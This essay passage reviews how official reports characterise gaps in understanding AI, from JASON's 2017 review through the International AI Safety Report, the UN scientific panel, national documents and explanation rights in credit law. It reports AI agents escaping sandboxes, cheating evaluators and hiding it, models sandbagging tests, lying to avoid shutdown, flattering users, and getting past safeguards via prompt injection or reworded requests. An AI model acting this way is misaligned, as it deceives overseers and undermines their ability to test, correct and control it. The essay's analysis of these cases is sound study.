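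Its recommendations followed from the weaker claim. It advised the Department of Defense to support a discipline of AI engineering, with a focus on the "ilities", and to test systems well outside their expected conditions. It also suggested using a network as one component of a larger system, with more conventional components supervising it. This could limit the damage from some failures without anyone having to explain how the network works.

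The report's consequences are harder to trace than those of the earlier two. DARPA (formerly ARPA) had already invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI in 2016, so JASON's report cannot have prompted it. Early coverage also highlighted other parts of the report. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) pointed to its distinction between AI and AGI, while Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* led with its view that fears of an existential threat were uninformed. JASON held that view partly because it expected that deep learning might contribute only modestly to AGI. That expectation now looks badly wrong, given the general-purpose models since built with deep learning, but the report's complaint about verification has held up much better.

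## The International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

The next major official review began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, and the second full report came out in February 2026. All of them cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide variety of tasks. Their assessment of how well anyone understands these models hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, although some of the reasons for it did.

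### Who controls the text

About 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated members of the report's Expert Advisory Panel, but the panel has limited power over the report. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, picks the writers and has the final say on scope, content and wording. Panel members meet at least twice to comment on drafts. If they cannot agree, the Chair decides, and anyone who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

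One panel member recorded a differing view in the interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland found the tone too negative and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. Seoighe also asked for more on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and called the neglect of human rights assessments a significant omission. The procedures for recording differing views covered only the first two publications. The contents page of the 2026 edition lists no section for such views, so it is hard to tell whether anyone on the panel objected.

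According to its disclaimers, the report does not represent the views of the governments that supported it, so it is better evidence of what a large group of researchers thinks than of what governments have agreed. By contrast, the *Preliminary Report* (2026) that the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence wrote for the UN represents a broad consensus among the panel's members. A US Commerce Department official sat on the panel for the interim International AI Safety Report, but Bengio and colleagues do not list the United States among the countries on the panel for the 2026 edition. By Bengio and colleagues' figures, American developers produced nearly two thirds of the notable models of 2024.

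The procedures also rule out policy recommendations. This lets countries that disagree about regulation use the same summary of the science, and leaves governments to decide questions of value, such as how much risk to accept. The interim report did not quite follow this rule. Its conclusion appealed to the precautionary principle and described "an urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into understanding the risks. The 2026 edition is stricter, and leaves even the decision to support research on safeguards to policymakers.

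Because the field moves quickly, the writers may cite work that has not been peer reviewed. The interim report lists other criteria for a good source, including clear methods, frank discussion of limitations and influence in the scientific community. Influence is hard to judge when a result is only a few weeks old. An asterisk marks any reference that an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors at AI companies.

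### From "understand little" to "difficult to predict"

The interim report has the bluntest wording. Its executive summary states, "Developers still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate", and its conclusion adds that researchers "currently cannot generate human-understandable accounts" of how models reach their outputs. The chapter on methods uses more qualified wording. It says that interpretability had sometimes helped researchers find vulnerabilities, but that nobody had an objective standard for checking an interpretation and different explanation methods often disagreed.

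The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, called the future of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain". Its wording on explanations was slightly more hopeful. A passage quoted in Ledryt's draft Wikipedia article, *International AI Safety Report*, says that techniques for explaining outputs "remain severely limited" but that researchers are making some progress. The October update covered models that reason step by step and, according to Wikipedia's entry, *International AI Safety Report*, included new evidence that AI was hard to monitor and control. The November update covered safeguards and risk management.

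In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "the inner workings of models remain poorly understood" and that new abilities and behaviour are "often difficult to predict, even for developers". They also softened the interim report's "cannot", writing that researchers "often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output". The softer wording fits the evidence better, because Anthropic's researchers had by then traced parts of the computation behind some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers.

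Meanwhile, testing had become harder because models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them, which the 2026 edition lists among the main developments of the previous year. Researchers therefore had more reason to doubt their test results, even though they could explain a little more about models than in 2024.

### What the 2026 edition says is missing

Bengio and colleagues describe three gaps in scientific understanding. Developers cannot reliably train a model to behave as they intend, researchers cannot reliably explain its outputs, and tests before release do not reliably reveal its dangers. These gaps mostly concern what particular models compute and how they will behave, and do not include the theoretical question of why large networks generalise at all.

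The first gap arises partly because training optimises only a stand-in for what developers want. Predicting the next word, for instance, is not the same as giving accurate and helpful answers. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Its behaviour during training could not have revealed the problem, because getting the coin and going to that spot had required the same actions.

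Bengio and colleagues write that interpretability techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. They cite twelve references for this, five of them marked as company research, so much of the criticism comes from organisations with an interest in the techniques succeeding. They also write that methods for analysing a model's internals are neither common nor known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating models. Google DeepMind found that simple probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, which supports this.

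But the report undersells one piece of research. It mentions in a single sentence that Anthropic had begun to analyse models' internals to study whether the models recognised when they were being tested, and cites the company's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That work showed that a clean test result was misleading, which is the kind of help that the rest of the chapter describes as lacking.

The 2026 edition also says interpretability has seen little use in production systems. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that it runs monitors in production based on tools that turn activations into text, although it did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

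The conclusion of the 2026 edition does not separate how models acquire abilities, why they behave as they do, and whether anyone can predict either. Its chapter on future capabilities makes a more careful claim about prediction, that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably "even as overall performance improves steadily". This matches the research on scaling laws, which forecast average loss much better than scores on particular tasks. The chapter also acknowledges that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps in ability are.

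Its example of a jump is less convincing. Models suddenly got much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. The models may already have had the ability before the prompt changed, so the example does not show that training produces abilities unpredictably.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean that a system's performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. The idea already appeared in the January 2025 edition. TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* cited that edition's remark that OpenAI's o3 had beaten every previous model on several tests of programming and reasoning, but that there was not yet evidence of how it performed on real tasks.

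One cause is that a test may not measure the ability it is named after. A model that knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 70%, and more if the wrong options are easy to rule out. Models may also have seen the questions in training, and most developers neither track nor disclose this.

Even a sound test can miss failures that occur in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Another group got past models' safety training by rewording harmful requests in the past tense.

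The term covers errors in opposite directions, so a government cannot correct for them by treating every score as too high. Tests tend to overstate how useful a system is, because real work is messier than a benchmark. In one study, an agent's code worked but still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality. Tests can also understate how dangerous a system is. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. During one such evaluation, o3's written reasoning raised the possibility of deliberately doing badly to be deployed.

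Research published since then supports the general claim but complicates the second kind of error. Google's study of easy problems found that models with almost the same average score could differ greatly in consistency. OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use found that all six models it examined behaved worse in the safety tests. Models that recognise a test therefore do not always look safer than they are, and nobody can assume in advance whether tests will make a new model look safer or less safe than it is in real use.

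### Safeguards

A developer that cannot explain or fully test a model can still try to limit the damage the model does. Bengio and colleagues review about 18 kinds of technical safeguard and give both a benefit and a weakness for nearly every one.

| Safeguard | Benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Keeps a model from learning dangerous subjects | Works less well for narrow behaviours than for broad subjects |
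| Training on human feedback | Teaches helpful behaviour | Can reward flattery and deception |
| Adversarial training | Teaches a model to resist known attacks | Attackers keep finding new ones |
| Unlearning | Suppresses particular knowledge | Often fails to last, and can affect other abilities |
| Monitoring internal activity | Can detect deception efficiently | Not yet robust or reliable |
| Monitoring the chain of thought | Helps reveal flawed or harmful reasoning | Training a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning can make it misleading |
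| Sandboxing | Keeps an agent from acting directly on the outside world | Also prevents some useful actions |

Some safeguards have improved. Companies' own figures show a falling success rate for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, but the rate was still fairly high in 2025. In these figures, an attack counts as successful if at least one of ten attempts works, which is a sensible standard because attackers can try again. If a single attempt works 5% of the time, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

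Because every safeguard sometimes fails, the report describes a strategy of combining several, called defence-in-depth. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only 0.1% get through all three. But if an attack that beats the first layer has a 50% chance of beating each of the others, 2.5% get through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 25 times as many. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities. Layers that use such models may therefore be less independent than the strategy requires.

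The report's assessment of sandboxing now looks incomplete. It lists only one weakness, that sandboxing keeps a system from doing some useful things, but a sandbox can also fail to contain the system. Claude and OpenAI's agents have both gained access to real systems outside their test environments. A fuller assessment would have said that sandboxes themselves need testing.

Mathematical proof would give stronger assurance than any of these safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that current proofs assume a model will be used under the same conditions in which it was tested. They add that the methods do not scale to large models. Like JASON, they compare AI unfavourably with older branches of engineering. Many safety-critical industries have to meet numerical reliability targets, and nobody can yet show that a general-purpose model meets one.

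### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do before these gaps close, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting on weak evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

Uncertainty about a risk can make it unclear whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million a year and would prevent an accident costing £100 million. It is worth having if the accident has more than a 1% chance of happening in a given year. If the evidence is consistent with both 0.1% and 5%, experts can agree about every study and still disagree about whether the safeguard is worth having.

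There are sometimes alternatives to acting now or waiting. The January 2025 edition described two that companies and governments were developing, according to the law firm Wiggin. New evidence of a risk could trigger safeguards planned in advance, or developers could have to provide evidence that a model was safe before releasing it. Both approaches depend on tests, so the evaluation gap weakens them. For example, if a test misses a danger, it won't trigger the safeguards. Several developers dealt with this problem in 2025 by adding safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

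Developers hold some of the missing evidence but do not publish it, including information about their training data, safety problems and internal tests. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from the gaps in science. The 2026 edition, released on 3 February, used evidence published before December 2025, so it could not cover the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic itself did not discover until August. More academic research would not have brought that case to a government's attention, because finding it required a search of the company's records.

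### Objections and replies

Speed is the hardest criticism to answer. The contributors produced the interim report in about six months, and Bengio acknowledged in a closing note that the short time had meant leaving out many important issues or covering them only briefly. But the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that the project had accomplished a great deal in a short time. The two updates of 2025 shortened the wait between editions, but a report that takes months to write and review still becomes outdated quickly.

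Two statements in the 2026 edition were soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that most experts agreed that general-purpose AI could not solve mathematics problems requiring novel insight. Within the year, AI systems had proved major open conjectures. They also estimated that agents could complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a person half an hour, and that this length was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, agents would reach eight-hour tasks after four doublings, or 28 months, in early 2028. By the end of 2026, leading models were often finishing tasks of that length, though not necessarily 80% of the time. Bengio and colleagues had warned that progress might accelerate, so their broad range of scenarios has held up better than these specific statements.

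A different worry is whose interests shape the text. Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, though he recognised that they did much of the relevant research. By 2026, 18 companies were reviewing drafts, but the writers decided which comments to accept, and none of the writers listed worked for a major AI developer. This seems a fair compromise. Bengio also has an interest in one of the research directions that the 2026 edition lists as potentially promising, AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to develop such systems. The report lists LawZero among his affiliations and gives the idea only a few lines among many others, so the risk of bias here is small, but the example shows why it matters that one person has the final say.

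*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that the January 2025 report relies too heavily on technical ideas, and argues that reliability is not the same as safety. A chatbot that always gives correct laboratory instructions is reliable, but it could help a malicious user cause harm. Harm can also come from interactions between people, organisations and software, even when every component works as designed. The 2026 edition partly addresses this objection by defining reliability and safety separately in its glossary and describing methods for tracing how accidents arise from such interactions. But its list of gaps in scientific understanding still focuses on models and tests, with little on the organisations that use them.

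The biggest change since the first edition is the narrower scope, which went against what some critics had asked for. In 2024 Bengio wanted the next report to say more about AI's effect on the environment and unequal access to its benefits. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and drops the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues reply that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest, and that other assessments, including the UN panel's, can cover the broader concerns.

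That is a reasonable division of labour, but it makes the science as a whole look weaker than it is. It leaves out subjects such as bias in AI systems, which the interim report had called a well-evidenced problem, and keeps those where evidence is scarce. Although the 2026 edition is a good guide to what researchers do not know about the most advanced models, it is a poor measure of how much they know about AI's effects in general.

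## The United Nations panel and national reviews

The UN's scientific panel on AI published its first assessment in July 2026, five months after the second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN assessment covers many more subjects than that report, including jobs, schools, farming, elections and child safety, but has much less on how models work. Several national documents describe the gaps in understanding how models work more bluntly, though not all of them are government-commissioned reviews.

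### Members, mandate and consensus

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Member states appointed its 40 members from the Secretary-General's shortlist. The members come from countries as far apart politically as China, Iran, Russia and the United States, and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate. The Panel published its report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting on 3 March and just before a meeting of governments in Geneva. In a press release, the UN (2026) called the report preliminary and promised a comprehensive one in 2027.

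The Panel's task is to record scientific evidence, agreement and disagreement without telling governments what to do. Its text reflects a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. In the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, the Chair settles disputes. The Panel does not explain how much agreement it required to include a statement, or which statements some members disputed.

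The General Assembly also restricted the Panel to non-military uses of AI. The report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and any military use of AI in chemical or biological technology. This is a loss for anyone who wants to know what science understands, because armed forces have strong reasons to ask how a network will behave in untested situations. JASON's 2017 review, which the Pentagon requested, focused on reliability.

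### Interpretability as an aid to testing

The Panel discusses interpretability mainly as a remedy for weak tests. Its chapter on evidence first reports rising scores, including an increase from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning. It then gives six reasons why assessing AI is hard. For instance, models may have memorised the answers or may detect that they are being tested. The Panel offers interpretability as one possible response, alongside harder tests and monitoring after release, because it may help find dangerous behaviour that a model has hidden.

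The Panel gives two examples of interpretability methods. One is the chain of thought, which it calls promising if the written reasoning is faithful and readable. The other is a classifier that uses a model's activations to predict, for example, whether the model is being honest. Neither would explain how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought often leaves out what influenced the model, as the experiments with planted hints showed. The classifier is a probe, so it might detect dishonesty without revealing the cause, though detection could still be enough for screening a model. The Panel rightly adds that outsiders would need deeper access to a closed model to check such a classifier on it.

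The Panel comes closest to explaining the models themselves when it discusses why they make things up. It writes that learning to predict the next token is powerful because language has regularities at many levels. A model learns both sentences and ways of transforming them, such as changing the subject or the tense. Replacing the name in the true sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" with any of a thousand others gives a fluent sentence that is nearly always false.

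This helps explain why fluent text is easier to produce than accurate text, but it only partly explains why training works. Regularities in the data make generalisation possible, but they do not explain why models learn those regularities instead of memorising the examples.

The Panel is much more direct about behaviour, writing that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This claim alone is modest, because no finite set of tests could provide such a guarantee and most ordinary software comes without one. It matters more because the Panel adds that agents have already violated instructions, including in laboratory experiments where models did so to avoid being shut down. The Panel does not estimate how often this happens. Its list of unsolved problems includes making agents behave as intended, keeping them from deceiving evaluators and keeping them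 controllable as they become more capable.

### A gap missing from the list

Near the end of the report, the Panel lists seven examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy
- how AI will affect employment
- how far it helps people make chemical or biological weapons
- its use of energy, water and minerals
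- the effects of its global supply chain
- whether governance instruments work
- how its effects on individuals add up to effects on societies

The list does not include how models work internally, though the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, describes this as poorly understood.

The difference seems to be mostly one of purpose. All seven areas concern the effects of AI or attempts to govern it, which every government has to deal with whether or not it has any AI researchers. The Panel also cites the International AI Safety Report several times and does not dispute its account of the science. Bengio said in the UN press release that capabilities were outpacing scientific understanding. The further briefs the Panel proposed have the same focus, covering subjects such as the environment, child safety and governance instruments. In November it published one on what countries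 need to benefit from AI. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network, the Panel found in that brief that countries can develop AI capacity without building the most advanced models.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first brief, in September, is further evidence that its members did not think the science was settled. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It describes agents that got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The brief explains how training can produce such behaviour, for instance through reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It gives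 no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

The July report's forecast for interpretability does look like a difference of judgement. The Panel expects "mature interpretability tools" in the medium term, but gives no dates and cites no study. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer aim mainly for a complete account of how networks work. The forecast is plausible if "mature" means monitors that reliably catch some kinds of bad behaviour, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect tools that can explain most of what a large model does any time soon.

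The Panel described its list as examples, so an omission does not mean that science has dealt with the topic. But a minister who read only those two pages could easily conclude that the remaining questions about AI were social and economic.

### Salvaggio on the definition of AI

The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that this definition leaves out the people who build the systems. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined AI partly by its "human-defined objectives" and described it as designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the word "designed", but the Panel's definition omits it and any mention of objectives.

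Salvaggio's main example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed" this tendency. Salvaggio responds that companies strengthened it by training on human feedback and then released the product. Salvaggio concludes that the Panel "mistakes engineered behavior for emergent behavior".

"Engineered" is too strong. Developers chose to reward the answers that people preferred, but this doesn't mean they set out to build a model that flatters, and nobody chose the weights that produce the flattery. A company can still be responsible for something it neither intended nor understands, as a drug maker can be for a side effect. Salvaggio's case for naming developers therefore doesn't depend on the claim that the behaviour was designed, or on Salvaggio's claim elsewhere in the article that models do not learn to infer.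 Nanda and colleagues' small network learned in training to add numbers as if on a clock face, a method they had not programmed into it.

Salvaggio's criticism is more convincing where the Panel leaves out how an experiment worked. The Panel mentions models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down" and cites one review from 2024, but it does not say which models did this or what goal the researchers had given them. Readers need both to judge whether to expect the same behaviour elsewhere. But the Panel says more about developers than Salvaggio allows. For example, it writes that development and deployment choices determine how persuasive a model is.

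Salvaggio also warned that the definition would spread into policy. Two months later, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, used it word for word. But the committee still considered the role of developers, complaining that the law does not target the people who "create and shape the systems".

### Misalignment or misconduct

A note in the Panel's September brief bears on Salvaggio's objection, though the Panel did not present it as a reply. The Panel explained that words such as "goal", "cheat" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour, that they did not imply humanlike minds, and that the behaviour they described followed from "deliberate corporate choices".

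Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), three researchers from Umeå in Sweden, argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel did not keep to this. They point to a passage comparing the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people, and another describing agents that "willingly" risked their own reward to benefit the group. They say that chains of thought and messages between agents reflect only what is plausible given the training data and the context, so nobody should read intentions into them. In their view, the system did what its makers had built it to do. OpenAI gave it a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching that goal and enforced the rules weakly.

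The warning about intentions is sound, but the account of written reasoning is overstated. Cutting a model's written reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it changes the answer on some tasks, so the text can be part of the computation even though it is an unreliable record of it. The agents' messages alone are also not enough to establish whether they had anything worth calling a motive.

Both diagnoses of the incident may be right. The UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) names the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The more serious worry it describes is that agents may acquire their own goals from the way developers now train them. Better security might have stopped these agents, but it would not have explained why training produced agents that looked for a way out. Knowing that security was neglected may be enough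 to assign blame, but not to predict what the next model will do.

### Whether the Panel is independent

The Umeå group had already criticised the July report on other grounds. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. The Panel also published no declarations of its members' interests. The group could not tell whether governments can filter the Panel's findings, as they do in climate science by approving the main summary line by line. They stress that none of this is evidence of capture.

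The most important complaint from Tucker and colleagues here is that the Panel played down disagreements, which the General Assembly wanted on the record. The forecast of mature interpretability tools is a good example. Researchers disagree sharply about how much such tools can achieve, and it would be useful to know whether the Panel's machine learning specialists agreed with the forecast or just didn't object to it. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish competing views and state how confident it is in each finding.

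They also find it inconsistent that the Panel warns about developers testing their own models and then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The criticism is fair, but the problem is hard to avoid because outsiders usually get little access to the leading models. A panel that rejected all such evidence would have almost nothing to report about them. The Panel could at least mark which findings came from companies, as the International AI Safety Report does with an asterisk.

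In September the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after a newspaper investigated the Panel's links to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). The acknowledgement strengthens the case for publishing members' interests, though it does not show that money affected any finding. The critics also disclosed connections of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has itself received Omidyar money.

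Some tension of this sort is inherent in this work. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

### National documents, by type

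Governments and legislatures have also described the gap in documents of their own, which carry different kinds of authority.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California commissioned a state-level expert review in September 2024, after vetoing a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, came out in June 2025. It focuses mainly on what developers don't disclose, such as where training data come from and how companies test models before release. More disclosure would help outsiders predict a model's behaviour, but people who already have the model's weights would still not learn from it how the model works.

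In 2018 Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of the French parliament, delivered a report on AI strategy that the prime minister had requested. He described algorithms whose inputs and outputs people could observe but whose internal workings they did not understand well, and called for research on explaining them.

The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 is a policy paper, but its wording is as strong as any scientific panel's. It says the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood. According to the plan, specialists know in general how language models work but often cannot explain a particular output, which makes behaviour hard to predict and the systems hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. This reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because an explanation of one output may reveal little about the next, and a model can be predictable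 on familiar tasks even if no one can explain its behaviour.

A Chinese national standards committee issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025, with guidance from the country's internet regulator. The framework treats poor explainability as a risk inherent in deep learning, because the models are so complex that their outputs are hard to predict and to trace to a cause. The US government describes this problem in much the same way, although the two governments disagree about a great deal in AI policy.

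The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence for its inquiry, which it published in September 2026. The committee calls AI systems opaque, or a "black box", because people cannot tell why a system gave a particular result. It adds that people often do not know that an AI system has affected them.

Secrecy and a lack of scientific understanding are separate problems. The committee's examples include software that profiles prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline. Some of these programs are simple enough for an expert to follow, and are opaque only because their owners will not disclose how they work. In either case, the worker has no explanation to challenge. The remedies differ, however, because a court can order a company to disclose a formula but cannot make it explain a neural network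 that it does not understand.

The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is harder to classify. Singapore's AI Safety Institute publishes it, and its first edition grew out of a conference of researchers and set priorities for their work. A companion report gives ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including legibility. Such a principle sets a goal for developers but is not evidence that anyone knows how to reach it.

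The table sorts the documents by whether they address why training works, how a model reaches an answer, or how it will behave in new situations.

| Document | Type | Who asked | Who wrote it | Question addressed | How strongly it states the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel's preliminary report, 2026 | Commissioned review | UN General Assembly | 40 experts | Mainly how models will behave | Strongly on behaviour, mildly on inner workings |
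| California report, 2025 | Commissioned review | State governor | Outside experts | Mainly how models will behave | Moderately, with the stress on missing disclosure |
| Villani report, 2018 | Commissioned review led by a legislator | French prime minister | Villani and a small team | How a model reaches an answer | Strongly |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Policy paper | US president | White House officials | How a model reaches an answer, and therefore how it will behave | Strongly |
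| China's Framework 2.0, 2025 | Official technical framework | Internet regulator, which guided the work | National standards committee | How a model reaches an answer and how it will behave | Strongly, as a risk built into deep learning |
| UK Joint Committee report, 2026 | Parliamentary inquiry | The committee itself | Members of both Houses | How a system reached a decision about a person | Strongly, and about AI systems in general |

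Commissioned experts are no blunter than politicians. The UN Panel had the most scientists, but its language about the inner workings of AI systems is, if anything, the mildest. None of the national documents gives much space to why training works at all, which is the question theorists find most puzzling. Governments can probably ignore that question for now, because a regulator with a full answer might still not know whether a particular model was safe.

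### What AI researchers expect

These documents mostly describe the present. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues about the future, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the system would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could understand.

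Of the 912 people who answered, only 20% thought this was more likely than not. The median answer was "unlikely", meaning a probability between 10% and 40%. If the 912 were a random sample of the field, the margin of error on the 20% would be less than three percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether people who publish on AI in general are good judges of progress in interpretability, which few of them study.

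Respondents were more hopeful about 2043. When Grace and colleagues asked whether at least some state-of-the-art systems that year could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, the median answer was an even chance. The difference shouldn't all be credited to 15 more years of research, because the earlier question was about typical systems, while a single trustworthy model would be enough for a yes in 2043.

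The survey broadly supports the strong wording in the national documents, since most respondents expected that users would still not understand AI systems for years. But researchers answered it in 2023, before developers released the current generation of models that write out long chains of thought, and before anyone had traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin". It is hard to guess how these developments would change the answers, because models now offer far more explanation than they did then, but experiments have shown that the explanation often leaves something out.

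The 2028 result is compatible with the UN Panel's forecast of mature interpretability tools, because the survey was about what users would be able to know, not what specialists could find out. A trained analyst, for example, has typically needed an hour or two to understand an attribution graph. Even a much faster and more reliable tool could be of no use to someone who wants to know why a system turned down their loan.

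## What the gaps mean for regulation

The AI laws now in force mostly require much less than explaining how a model works. A lender has to give a reason for refusing a loan, and a developer has to test its most capable models and report serious accidents. Proposals in Britain would make a model's release depend on evidence that it is safe, which is much harder to supply.

### The right to a reason

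An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk in an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that data protection law gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation".

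That explanation has to cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in plain and concise language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because few people could use either to challenge the decision. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

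This right covers decisions that a machine makes alone, but lenders cannot easily avoid it by buying a score from someone else. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated the score itself as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the maker to design the system so that the businesses using it can interpret its output. Article 86 entitles a person to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, even if a human made the final choice.

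Neither duty is much use to borrowers yet. Amendments in 2026 moved the deadline for most of these systems back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). The delay covers Article 13. Article 86 is in a later chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before the new deadline. The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

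In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. But under the regulation's official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can simply give "length of residence" as a reason.

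### One refusal, several true reasons

A made-up case shows how far these explanations can be from an account of the computation. Suppose a lender's network has learned this rule, with money in thousands of euros:

score = income − 2 × max(0, debt − 2 × years at address)

The pass mark is 18. An applicant earns 30, owes 10 and has lived at her address for one year. Her score is 30 − 2 × (10 − 2) = 14, so the lender refuses her application.

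The lender tells her she would have got the loan with debts of €8,000 instead of €10,000. This is true because her score would have been 30 − 2 × 6 = 18, and anyone who can run the model can check it without looking inside. Her lawyer can also use this explanation. If the lender's records include a €3,000 loan she has already repaid, her score should have been 20 and the refusal was a mistake.

But she would also have passed with an income of €34,000, or after two years at her address instead of one. The lender can choose which of these explanations to give. If the address rule disadvantages recent immigrants, her lawyer would want to know, but an explanation about debt wouldn't reveal it.

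Now suppose the lender had used a different rule:

score = income − 2 × debt + 4 × years at address

This rule also gives her 14 points, and the same three changes would each have got her the loan. All three explanations are therefore accurate under both rules, and none of them shows which rule the lender uses. But the rules score other people differently. Someone who earns 15, owes 2 and has lived at one address for five years scores 15 under the network's rule and 31 under this one. A faithful account of the network would have to show that debt counts only above an allowance that grows with time at the address.

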